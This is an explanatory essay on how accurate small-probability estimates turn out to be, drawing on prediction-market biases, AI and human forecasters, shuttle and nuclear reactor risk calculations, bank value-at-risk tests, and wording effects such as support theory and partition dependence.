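### Are buyers wrong, or are prices stuck?

A price can be too high without anyone overestimating the probability, for example because of fees. Kalshi charged people who accepted an existing offer 0.07 × P(1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. For a cheap contract, that is just under 7 percent of the price, far too little to explain a 60 percent loss. People who posted their own offers paid no fee at the time, and they also lost money on cheap contracts.

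Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, shows that a fee on winnings generally pushes the price of an unlikely outcome below its true probability, yet buyers of such contracts still lose the largest share of their money after fees. So buyers' losses alone don't prove that a price overstates the probability.

Tied-up money matters more for distant events. Someone who sells a contract at price P has to set aside 1 − P until the outcome is known. If the event has a 1 percent chance and the seller could earn interest r elsewhere over the same period, selling is worthwhile only if

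(1 − P)(1 + r) < 0.99.

At 5 percent interest over a year, the seller needs a price above 5.7 cents, so a contract could trade at 5 cents even if most traders knew the chance was 1 percent, as long as a few people wanted to buy. Over ten days, the seller needs only about 1.1 cents. Page and Clemen (2013) used this mechanism to explain a longshot bias in markets that last more than a month. The explanation fits Le's finding that Kalshi prices lean further towards 50 percent more than a month before the outcome than in the final hour. But it can't explain most of the losses that Bürgi and colleagues found within ten days of closing.

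The minimum price probably explains some of the losses on cheap contracts. Kalshi contracts trade in whole cents, so nobody can pay less than 1 cent. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, a buyer at 1 cent loses 90 percent on average. Suppose half the cheap contracts are like this, and the other half cost 5 cents and pay out 4.5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 10 percent. The average loss across all of them is then 50 percent, although the 5-cent prices are nearly right. Some buyers at 1 cent may also be traders who sold earlier and are closing their positions to get their money back, rather than betting on the event.

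The gap between buying and selling prices adds a further cost. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found that this gap was 13 to 18 percent of the price on Polymarket's least likely contracts, and attributes it mainly to the risk market makers take. Even if the midpoint between the two prices is exactly right, someone who accepts the seller's price overpays by 6.5 to 9 percent.

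Mistaken beliefs could still contribute to the bias. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the Kalshi pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. This shows that such beliefs would be enough to cause the bias, but not that they did. The bias also varies between markets. Prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an early exchange that charged no fees, showed no favourite-longshot bias. In Le's data, prices for Kalshi weather contracts within six hours of closing were usually too extreme, so unlikely weather happened more often than the prices implied.

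### Polymarket and the problem of averaging

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), the largest study so far, used 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate the return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways, and the result depends heavily on how researchers count.

| What counts equally | Average return below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% |
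| Each contract | −6.30% |
| Each event, with related contracts combined | +4.09% |

The 95 percent interval for the first figure includes zero, despite the hundreds of millions of trades. The second figure is statistically significant and corresponds to events priced at 5 cents happening about 4.7 percent of the time, a much smaller error than on Kalshi.

The average return can change sign depending on whether it is taken over contracts or events. For example, a party nomination might have 30 long-shot candidates, none of whom wins, while ten unrelated events have one 5-cent contract each, of which one pays out. The average return is then −50 percent over the 40 contracts but +82 percent over the 11 events. Polymarket has up to 144 contracts under one event, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that events with many contracts tended to have worse returns on long shots.

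On Polymarket, bets on long shots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports. The losses persisted in markets without reported fees and in markets where traders could tie up less money by using the same collateral for several contracts, so neither fees nor tied-up money can fully explain them.

Sports bettors on Kalshi overpay for combinations. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million sports trades and bets that pay only if several teams all win. Four independent wins at 30 percent each, for example, have a joint probability of 0.8 percent. Such bets cost more than the product of the separate prices, and the excess grew with the number of teams. This held even when the separate prices were almost perfectly calibrated, so a market can price each team accurately and still overprice an unlikely combination.

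### AI forecasters at the extremes

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of real events. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and for these, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, with that price. On the Brier score, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price, and none clearly did better.

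About half the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Relative to the market, entries' Brier scores were 0.035 worse on these questions than on those priced near 50 percent. For scale, forecasting 20 percent when the true probability is 1 percent adds 0.036 to the expected score. Part of the gap may reflect late news, because the benchmark compares entries with the market price on the due date, and the entries were made without that price.

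These results suggest that many AI systems move away from near-certain market prices when they should stay with them. They don't show whether the systems' 1 percent forecasts come true too often or too rarely, because the Brier score penalises both errors and barely distinguishes 1 percent from 0.1 percent. Systems that copy the price also repeat the market's errors. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market.

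There is also no good human comparison at the extremes. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and just 57 of their market questions have resolved. A smaller share of those are near 0 or 100 percent than in the full set. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who, in early 2026, expected calibration and "knowing when not to be confident" to be among the hardest things for AI to get right. Good Judgment sells human forecasts. The parity result came out five months after that comment, but it is an average over all questions, so it doesn't settle whether the superforecaster was right.

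### How people can be too low and too high at once

Experts and tournament forecasters called too many things impossible, while market prices for unlikely events are often too high. Both findings can be true because people can underestimate some unlikely events and overestimate others. Suppose a forecaster faces 1,000 events that each have a 2 percent chance. The forecaster gives 900 of them a zero, but can vividly imagine how the other 100 might happen and gives those 15 percent. On average, 18 of the "impossible" events happen, as do 2 of the other 100, which makes the 15 percent forecasts more than seven times too high.

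Random error is enough to produce this pattern. Grouping forecasts by stated probability puts those that erred downwards in the lowest group and more of those that erred upwards in higher groups. Averaging many people's answers removes much of this error. If ten people each dismissed a different 90 percent of the events, their average would be 1.5 percent for every event, close to the truth. This may be why individual answers of 1 percent on Metaculus looked so bad while the medians did not.

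Market prices also combine many opinions, but the minimum price and the cost of selling keep low prices from falling further. A price of 1 cent on Kalshi is therefore best read as "about 1 percent or less", whereas a person who forecasts zero has often just stopped considering the possibility.

### Why someone asked the question

People rarely choose the events they ask forecasting questions about at random. Suppose the world has 200 countries and two coups a year, so the base rate is 1 percent per country. A forecasting platform posts questions about the 20 countries most in the news, where on average 1.5 of the two coups take place. The rate is then 7.5 percent among the platform's questions and about 0.3 percent in the other 180 countries. If a forecaster gives every country a 1 percent chance, those forecasts will look much too low on the platform, though they would look much too high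 if the questions covered only the other 180 countries.

Tetlock and Karvetski asked about plausible nuclear powers and left out countries like Iceland and Fiji, so 5 of their 42 country questions, or 12 percent, ended in a nuclear declaration within 25 years. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries in both 1988 and 1997, the same five declarations would have been about 1.2 percent of the questions. Someone who gave every question a probability of zero would have been wrong about ten times as often on the shorter list.

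Selection can also work in the other direction. A dramatic news story may prompt dozens of questions about events that remain extremely unlikely, and forecasters who treat a question's existence as evidence that the event is more likely will then go too high. Manifold users created thousands of markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024. Of the 6,082 in the analysis, 16 percent resolved "yes", and early prices were less accurate than a forecast of 16 percent for every market.

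A platform's overall record can hide large differences between topics. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* found that, with "no" counted as 0 and "yes" as 1, the average outcome in a category ranged from 0 to 0.78, even after leaving out the most extreme categories. In a category where no question has resolved "yes" yet, every forecast above zero looks too high.

Platforms could reduce this problem by drawing countries at random, asking whether each will have a coup within a year, and counting one early forecast per person. But at a base rate of 1 percent, only about one of 100 such questions would resolve yes, and few volunteers are likely to want to answer them all.

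## How did engineers' and banks' calculated small risks turn out?

Forecasters and traders mostly estimate small probabilities by judgement, while engineers and banks calculate them from models of how machines fail or prices move. The calculated probabilities can be far smaller than any a person would give without a model.

### Two shuttles in 135 flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers gave the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose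 only one.

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. The loss rate was 1.5 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 5.2 percent. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in 1.1 million if the managers had been right, and 39 percent if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

This comparison slightly favors the engineers, because Feynman interviewed them after *Challenger*. The 110 later flights included one loss, which gives an interval of 0.02 to 5 percent for the chance of loss per flight. That range includes both 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The managers' figure fits poorly even with those flights alone, since it implies only about a 1 in 900 chance of any loss among them.

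Before the *Challenger* accident, Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison with earlier rockets because those rockets carried no people. They also cited their own successes, but the 24 safe flights before the accident rule out only a risk above about 12 percent.

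On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In tests, a ring failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion on one flight, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint. Near misses like these help in checking a small probability because they happen much more often than disasters.

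The flight record is less informative about individual parts. For the main engines, NASA managers again put the risk at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The main engines caused neither loss. By the rule of three, 135 flights without a loss caused by the engines rule out only risks above 2.2 percent, so the record is consistent with all four estimates.

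### Which reactor accidents count?

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the chance of a serious accident. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each failure occurs, and combine the estimates. Multiplying several modest probabilities gives a tiny one. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recalls that in 1966 General Electric put the risk of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because three subsystems would all have to fail and each would fail only once in 100 years.

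That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood that disables all three subsystems comes once in 10,000 years, the true risk is about 100 times the calculated one. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the tsunami knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had independently had a 10 percent chance of failing per year, the chance of losing 12 together would have been about one in 100 billion.

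The first large American assessment, in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Later calculations for 61 US reactors give about the same average for core damage, a somewhat milder condition (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission). So the calculated figure to compare with experience is about 5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years.

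Analysts disagree about how many accidents there have been. The highest count in the table is from the physicist Thomas Cochran, reproduced by Siu and colleagues, and includes experimental reactors that supplied electricity. Raju excludes those reactors but includes partial meltdowns at commercial reactors in France and East Germany. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1967 accident in Scotland. The intervals treat the accidents in each row as independent.

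| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents per 100,000 reactor-years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 11 | 14,400 | 76 (38 to 137) |
| Raju, three Fukushima reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 52 (23 to 103) |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 39 (14 to 86) |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 27 (7 to 69) |
| United States only | 1 | 3,840 | 26 (0.7 to 145) |

All the worldwide counts give rates significantly above 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, though Rose and Sweeting's count does so only narrowly. No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima, and the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, had counted 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026. Four accidents in that time give a rate of 19 per 100,000, with an interval that starts at 5.3.

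Counting Fukushima as one event or three can change whether the calculated risk looks too low. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Raju, 2012) counts three core-damage events in total if Fukushima is one event and five if it is three, and compares them with a more cautious calculated frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Over 15,000 reactor-years, that frequency implies 1.5 events. If it were correct, there would be a 19 percent chance of three or more events, but only a 2 percent chance of five or more. Raju counts Fukushima as three because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years. That is right for estimating the average rate of damaged reactors, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent accidents.

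Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors. Calculated accident frequencies differ more than tenfold between American plants alone, and operators changed many plants after Three Mile Island. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some experts go further and consider every reactor too distinctive for anyone to assign it a risk. The American record doesn't contradict the American calculations. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is 17 percent. But the worldwide record does show that this rate was too low as an average for all the reactors that actually ran.

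The parts of these calculations that engineers can check have been fairly accurate. Siu and colleagues report that failure rates for components generally agreed with operating experience, as did reliability estimates for four of five types of safety system. Early assessments overestimated how often accidents would begin, because they relied on expert judgement. The worldwide discrepancy may therefore come from events that disable many components together and from accident sequences that nobody listed, though differences between countries may explain some of it.

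Manufacturers give much lower figures for newer designs. Areva calculated a rate of 7 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years for its European Pressurised Reactor. Raju concludes that past accidents virtually rule this out, even if safety has improved exponentially, and puts the probability that the figure is right at no more than one in 100 billion. But he assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than his historical average, so his assumption excludes in advance the improvement that Areva claims.

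There is little evidence that operating experience alone could bring such an improvement. Rose and Sweeting estimate that a reactor's yearly chance of any known incident or accident fell from 1 percent in 1963 to 0.4 percent in 2010. A new design might still be far safer, but confirming Areva's figure by the rule of three would take 4.2 million accident-free reactor-years, or about 10,000 years with the world's 415 operating reactors.

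### The 250-day test for banks

Banks can check their small probabilities much faster. A bank's one-day 99 percent value-at-risk is the loss it has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the next day, according to its model. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, which national regulators apply, supervisors count on how many of the past 250 trading days losses exceeded this amount. A correct model would average 2.5 such days.

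A bank with up to 4 exceedances is in the green zone, one with 5 to 9 is in the yellow zone (amber in the current text), and one with 10 or more is in the red zone. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses through a multiplier, which is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the yellow zone, and is 2 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model. The next table uses binomial probabilities from the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assume independent days.

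| True daily chance of exceedance | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about one year in nine, and has a 68 percent chance of leaving it at least once in ten separate years. A model that understates the risk by half stays in the green zone 44 percent of the time. The committee acknowledges that no single cut-off keeps both errors small, so it created a middle, yellow zone. The first yellow multiplier is 13 percent above the green one. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, raising a limit by 13 percent reduces how often losses exceed it from 2 percent of the time to 1 percent. If extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies, the increase would have to be larger.

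The zones catch only models that understate risk. In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec proposed a test that also catches models that overstate it. For k exceedances in n days and a claimed probability p, calculate

2 × [k ln(k/(np)) + (n − k) ln((n − k)/(n(1 − p)))],

taking the first term as zero when k is 0, and reject the model if the result is above 3.84. Over 250 days, this means rejecting it for 7 or more exceedances or for none. The false rejection rate is meant to be 5 percent but is really 9.5 percent, mostly because a correct model has an 8.1 percent chance of producing no exceedances in a year. The test still misses a model with a true rate of 2 percent about three-quarters of the time.

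### Losses that come together

Neither method considers when the exceedances happen. In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen added a test of whether one exceedance makes another more likely the next day. Let a be the share of quiet days with an exceedance on the following day, b the same share for days that had an exceedance themselves, and r the share for all days together. If n₀₁ is the number of times an exceedance came right after a quiet day, and n₀₀, n₁₀ and n₁₁ are the corresponding counts, the likelihood of the sequence is

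L(a, b) = (1 − a)^n₀₀ a^n₀₁ (1 − b)^n₁₀ b^n₁₁.

The test rejects independence if 2 ln(L(a, b)/L(r, r)) is above 3.84. Suppose a bank has four exceedances in 250 days, on four consecutive days in the middle of the year. It stays in the green zone and scores only 0.8 on Kupiec's test, but it scores 23.5 on Christoffersen's because three of the four exceedances came the day after another. But the test compares only consecutive days, so it can miss exceedances that come every second day.

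Clustering matters because a bank that could survive four large losses spread over a year may not survive them in one week. It also means that the model did not adjust when conditions changed. In an extreme case, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceedances at the 99 percent level in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, as FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported. A correct model would have produced about 0.6 in that quarter and more than 20 in the quiet years before it. Over the full period of roughly 2,250 trading days, 16 exceedances come to 0.7 percent, which passes Kupiec's test, although the model was far too cautious for almost nine years and then badly underestimated risk. UBS's own review found that relying on value-at-risk was "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

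Other banks had a milder version of the same pattern. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that value-at-risk at several large banks was highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that exceedances during the crisis were too frequent and came in clusters. A later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), found the banks too conservative again after the crisis. At least part of the banks' failure was avoidable, because a standard statistical model that updates its estimate of volatility from recent trading results had fewer exceedances during the crisis, and they did not cluster.

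### Top-rated mortgage securities

Credit ratings imply probabilities too. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave top-rated collateralised debt obligations, which banks had assembled largely from mortgage bonds, a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. About 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

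These securities all depended on the same housing market, so their defaults are closer to one event than to thousands. Judging the ratings only by the years after a crash is also an example of the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that 28 percent of the securities default if house prices collapse nationwide, and none do otherwise. The 0.12 percent estimate would then be right if the chance of a collapse in any five years were 0.43 percent, or about once in 1,200 years. American house prices had already fallen steeply in the Great Depression, so the rating was almost certainly much too optimistic, though probably by less than a factor of 200.

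Simpler mortgage securities did much better. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that top-rated bonds backed directly by home loans had lost an average of 2.3 percent of their value by 2013. The worst failures were among securities for which the agencies' calculations depended most on how likely defaults were to happen together.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

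A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed).

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

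The same calculation applies to the European Pressurised Reactor. If there is a 10 percent chance that Areva's analysis missed something important, and the true frequency in that case is 1 in 10,000, the overall estimate is about 1 in 94,000 per year, 15 times Areva's figure. The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities, since a flaw that adds one in a million to a 1 percent risk makes no measurable difference.

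It is hard to estimate how often such arguments are flawed. We can't calculate a rate from the shuttle and the mortgage securities, because people remember them for having failed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are not retracted. But many flaws don't matter here, because correcting them would not substantially change the calculated risk.

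"Probing the Improbable" suggests examining the theory, the model and the calculation separately. In the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, the theory was adequate but the model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Long calculations offer many chances for error. One analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of a particle collider on Long Island producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent.

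*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference on catastrophic risks spoke of much smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number can't be taken at face value, because no human argument is reliable enough to support it.

But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily make the catastrophe likely. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its risk analysis. The analysis counted Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe Earth's destruction. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound.

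Much therefore depends on P(X | flawed), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they think it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Someone who put that chance at one in a million would get 0.65 expected deaths, well within the limit. They would disagree with Ord and colleagues about P(X | flawed), and the formula can't settle who is right.

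Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety report for the Geneva collider used three layers of argument in this way, the last based on the survival of dense stars that cosmic rays have long bombarded. As with the backup generators, the gain is smaller if one mistaken assumption can invalidate several layers.

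Data can also limit the damage that a flaw can do. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. Take this to mean one on the scale of the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Geologists know of no other since, so by the rule of three the chance is below about 1 in 22 million per year, whatever errors astronomers may have made in calculating orbits. Craters on the Moon provide a further check that does not depend on anyone having survived. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the orbital calculation is flawed, the second term adds at most

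0.001 × 1/22,000,000 ≈ 0.05 in a billion.

The estimate rises by no more than 5 percent, compared with a factor of a thousand in the first example.

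## Does dividing or rewording a question change small probabilities?

A safety analysis that leaves out floods will understate the chance of losing several backup generators at once. People who estimate by judgement could compensate for such omissions by assigning enough probability to "everything else". In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people do this.

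Researchers showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants divided 100 failures among the seven branches and gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8. A second group saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches, which the first group had given a combined 39 failures. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" 46.8, but gave it only 14. A third group, whose tree lacked the other three named branches, should have given it 61.1, but gave it only 22.7. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of the failures in the missing branches.

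Some participants may have counted a broken starter as a battery problem, which would explain part of the shortfall. Even so, on these figures the probability given to "all other problems" was too low by a factor of about three because nobody had named those problems.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. When someone compares a possibility A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

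P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A), the support for A, is how strong the evidence for A seems under that description. Listing the parts of an event reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. So if A₁ and A₂ together cover A,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In one experiment, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. One group put natural causes at 58 percent. Other students gave heart disease 22 percent, cancer 18 percent and other natural causes 33 percent, for a total of 73 percent. The total for unnatural causes was also higher, at 53 percent instead of 32, when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

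The formula implies that small probabilities are especially sensitive to this. Suppose a town engineer's support for "the water supply will fail this year" is 1 and for "it will keep working" is 99, so the engineer says 1 percent. A colleague then asks about "a burst main, a contaminated reservoir, a power cut at the pumps or any other failure", and the support for failure doubles to 2. The answer becomes 2/101, or almost 2 percent. If the engineer had started at 50 percent, the same doubling would have raised the answer only to 67 percent. Listing ways for the supply to keep working lowers the answer. If that doubled the 99 to 198, the engineer would say 0.5 percent. Questions about disasters usually list more ways for things to go wrong than to go right, which tends to push the answers up.

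Listing parts can also lower an estimate, depending on which parts the question mentions, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004. People gave death from "disease" a probability of about 55 percent, but death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" only about 40 percent, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. When people hear "disease" they think of typical cases such as cancer, and the list makes them think of less common ones. A question about a war starting "over fishing rights, a stray balloon or anything else" might therefore get a lower answer than a question about war that names no causes.

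Dividing an event into steps that must all happen has a different effect from listing alternative causes. *Forecasting and prediction* describes how the forecaster Eli Lifland split the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI before 2100 into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Lifland gave them 80, 85, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 35 percent. Many forecasters believe this method improves accuracy because errors in the separate steps cancel, but they cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose an event requires ten steps, each with a true probability of 80 percent, so that its overall probability is 10.7 percent. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 60 percent will arrive at 0.6 percent. Someone who gives 20 percent to each of four steps with a true probability of 10 percent will arrive at an overall estimate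 16 times too high.

### Equal shares

The number of possibilities a question suggests also affects the answer, even when the wording doesn't remind people of anything they had overlooked. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and the answers leaned towards one half. They asked others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. This wording suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and the answers leaned towards one seventh.

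Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found the same pattern when people assigned probabilities to a list of options. They concluded that people start by giving each option an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Researchers call this partition dependence. One way to write it is

p/(1 − p) = (a/b)^(1 − λ) × r^λ,

where a is the number of listed options that make up the event, b is the number of other options, and r is the odds that the person's evidence alone would support. The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores the evidence, to 1, for someone who ignores the list.

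Suppose a shipping company asks a manager what will cause its next long delay and lists five options, including piracy. The manager gives piracy 1 percent. The company then replaces "piracy" with four options: hijacking, robbery at anchor, kidnapping of the crew and other piracy. This raises a from 1 to 4 and multiplies the odds of piracy by 4^(1 − λ). With λ at 0.7, the four options together get 1.5 percent, and with λ at 0.5 they get 2 percent. Dividing each of the other causes into four as well would bring piracy back to 1 percent.

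The original 1 percent was also subject to this effect. With λ at 0.7, the manager's evidence alone would have supported only 0.25 percent, and the pull toward an equal share of one in five raised the estimate fourfold.

The effect on small probabilities could be larger if people instead take a weighted average of the equal share and the probability that their evidence supports. With a weight of 5 percent on equal shares, they would give each of five options at least 1 percent, even one they thought impossible. If that option were split into four, making eight options in total, the four together would get at least 2.5 percent.

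### Does expertise help?

Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about a subject relied less on the list. But top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking people for probabilities, still showed the effect. Direct experience doesn't remove it completely either. Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) showed people coloured shapes that appeared with different frequencies, then asked how likely each colour or shape was. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and equal shares. People who were more confident in what they had learned were usually less affected, but not when the wording made the equal shares especially obvious.

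Doctors make similar errors when judging a patient's chances. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) described a heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each doctor for the probability of only one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four average answers added up to 164 percent. Tetlock's political experts also gave probabilities that totaled more than 100 percent after working through detailed scenarios, and the open-minded thinkers who usually forecast best were more affected than the others.

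Superforecasters have done better on a related test. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that one group of ordinary tournament forecasters gave the Syrian government a 40 percent chance of falling within three months, and another group gave it a 41 percent chance of falling within six. The superforecasters' answers were 15 and 24 percent. If the risk stays constant, 15 percent in three months implies about 28 percent in six, so they accounted for most of the effect of the longer period. These are mid-range probabilities, though, and the test didn't require forecasters to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

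### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a survey run alongside the XPT, a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated risks to humanity. According to the tournament's report, the organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for the superforecasters and 6 percent for the experts.

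In a follow-up, the organisers showed ten events with known probabilities to respondents from the same sample. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median estimate | Percentage | 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
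| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The relative size of the two risks barely changed, with AI extinction 40 percent as likely as extinction from any cause in the first column and half as likely in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of how the risks compare but very little idea of their absolute probabilities. Even surveys that ask for percentages can disagree widely. Rethink Priorities (2024) mentions an earlier US survey in which the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent.

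Both columns are hard to believe. A 5 percent risk by 2100 is about 1 in 1,500 per year. Humanity could hardly have survived that for 200,000 years, so the answer makes sense only if almost all of the danger is new. The asteroid estimate that Ord and colleagues cite, one in a billion per year, comes to about 1 in 13 million by 2100. Someone who accepts that estimate and answers 1 in 15 million for all causes together assigns no risk to war, disease or anything else, unless they think some people would probably survive the impact.

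In the follow-up, respondents gave odds instead of percentages and also saw examples, several of them very rare events. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more. One argued that people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95 and see odds mostly in lotteries, so "0.1 percent" feels small while "1 in 1,000" feels large. Very small probabilities are also easier to write as odds, since 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067 percent. Another reader suspected the examples and proposed a test in which some people would see the rare examples written as percentages, and others would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5, written as odds. A complete test would need four groups, covering percentages and odds, each with and without the examples.

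Some evidence suggests that the examples matter. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further survey of the public in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger notes that these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may just mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, their number isn't really an estimate, and multiplying it by the world's population to calculate expected deaths would be a mistake.

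People can use high percentages just as loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

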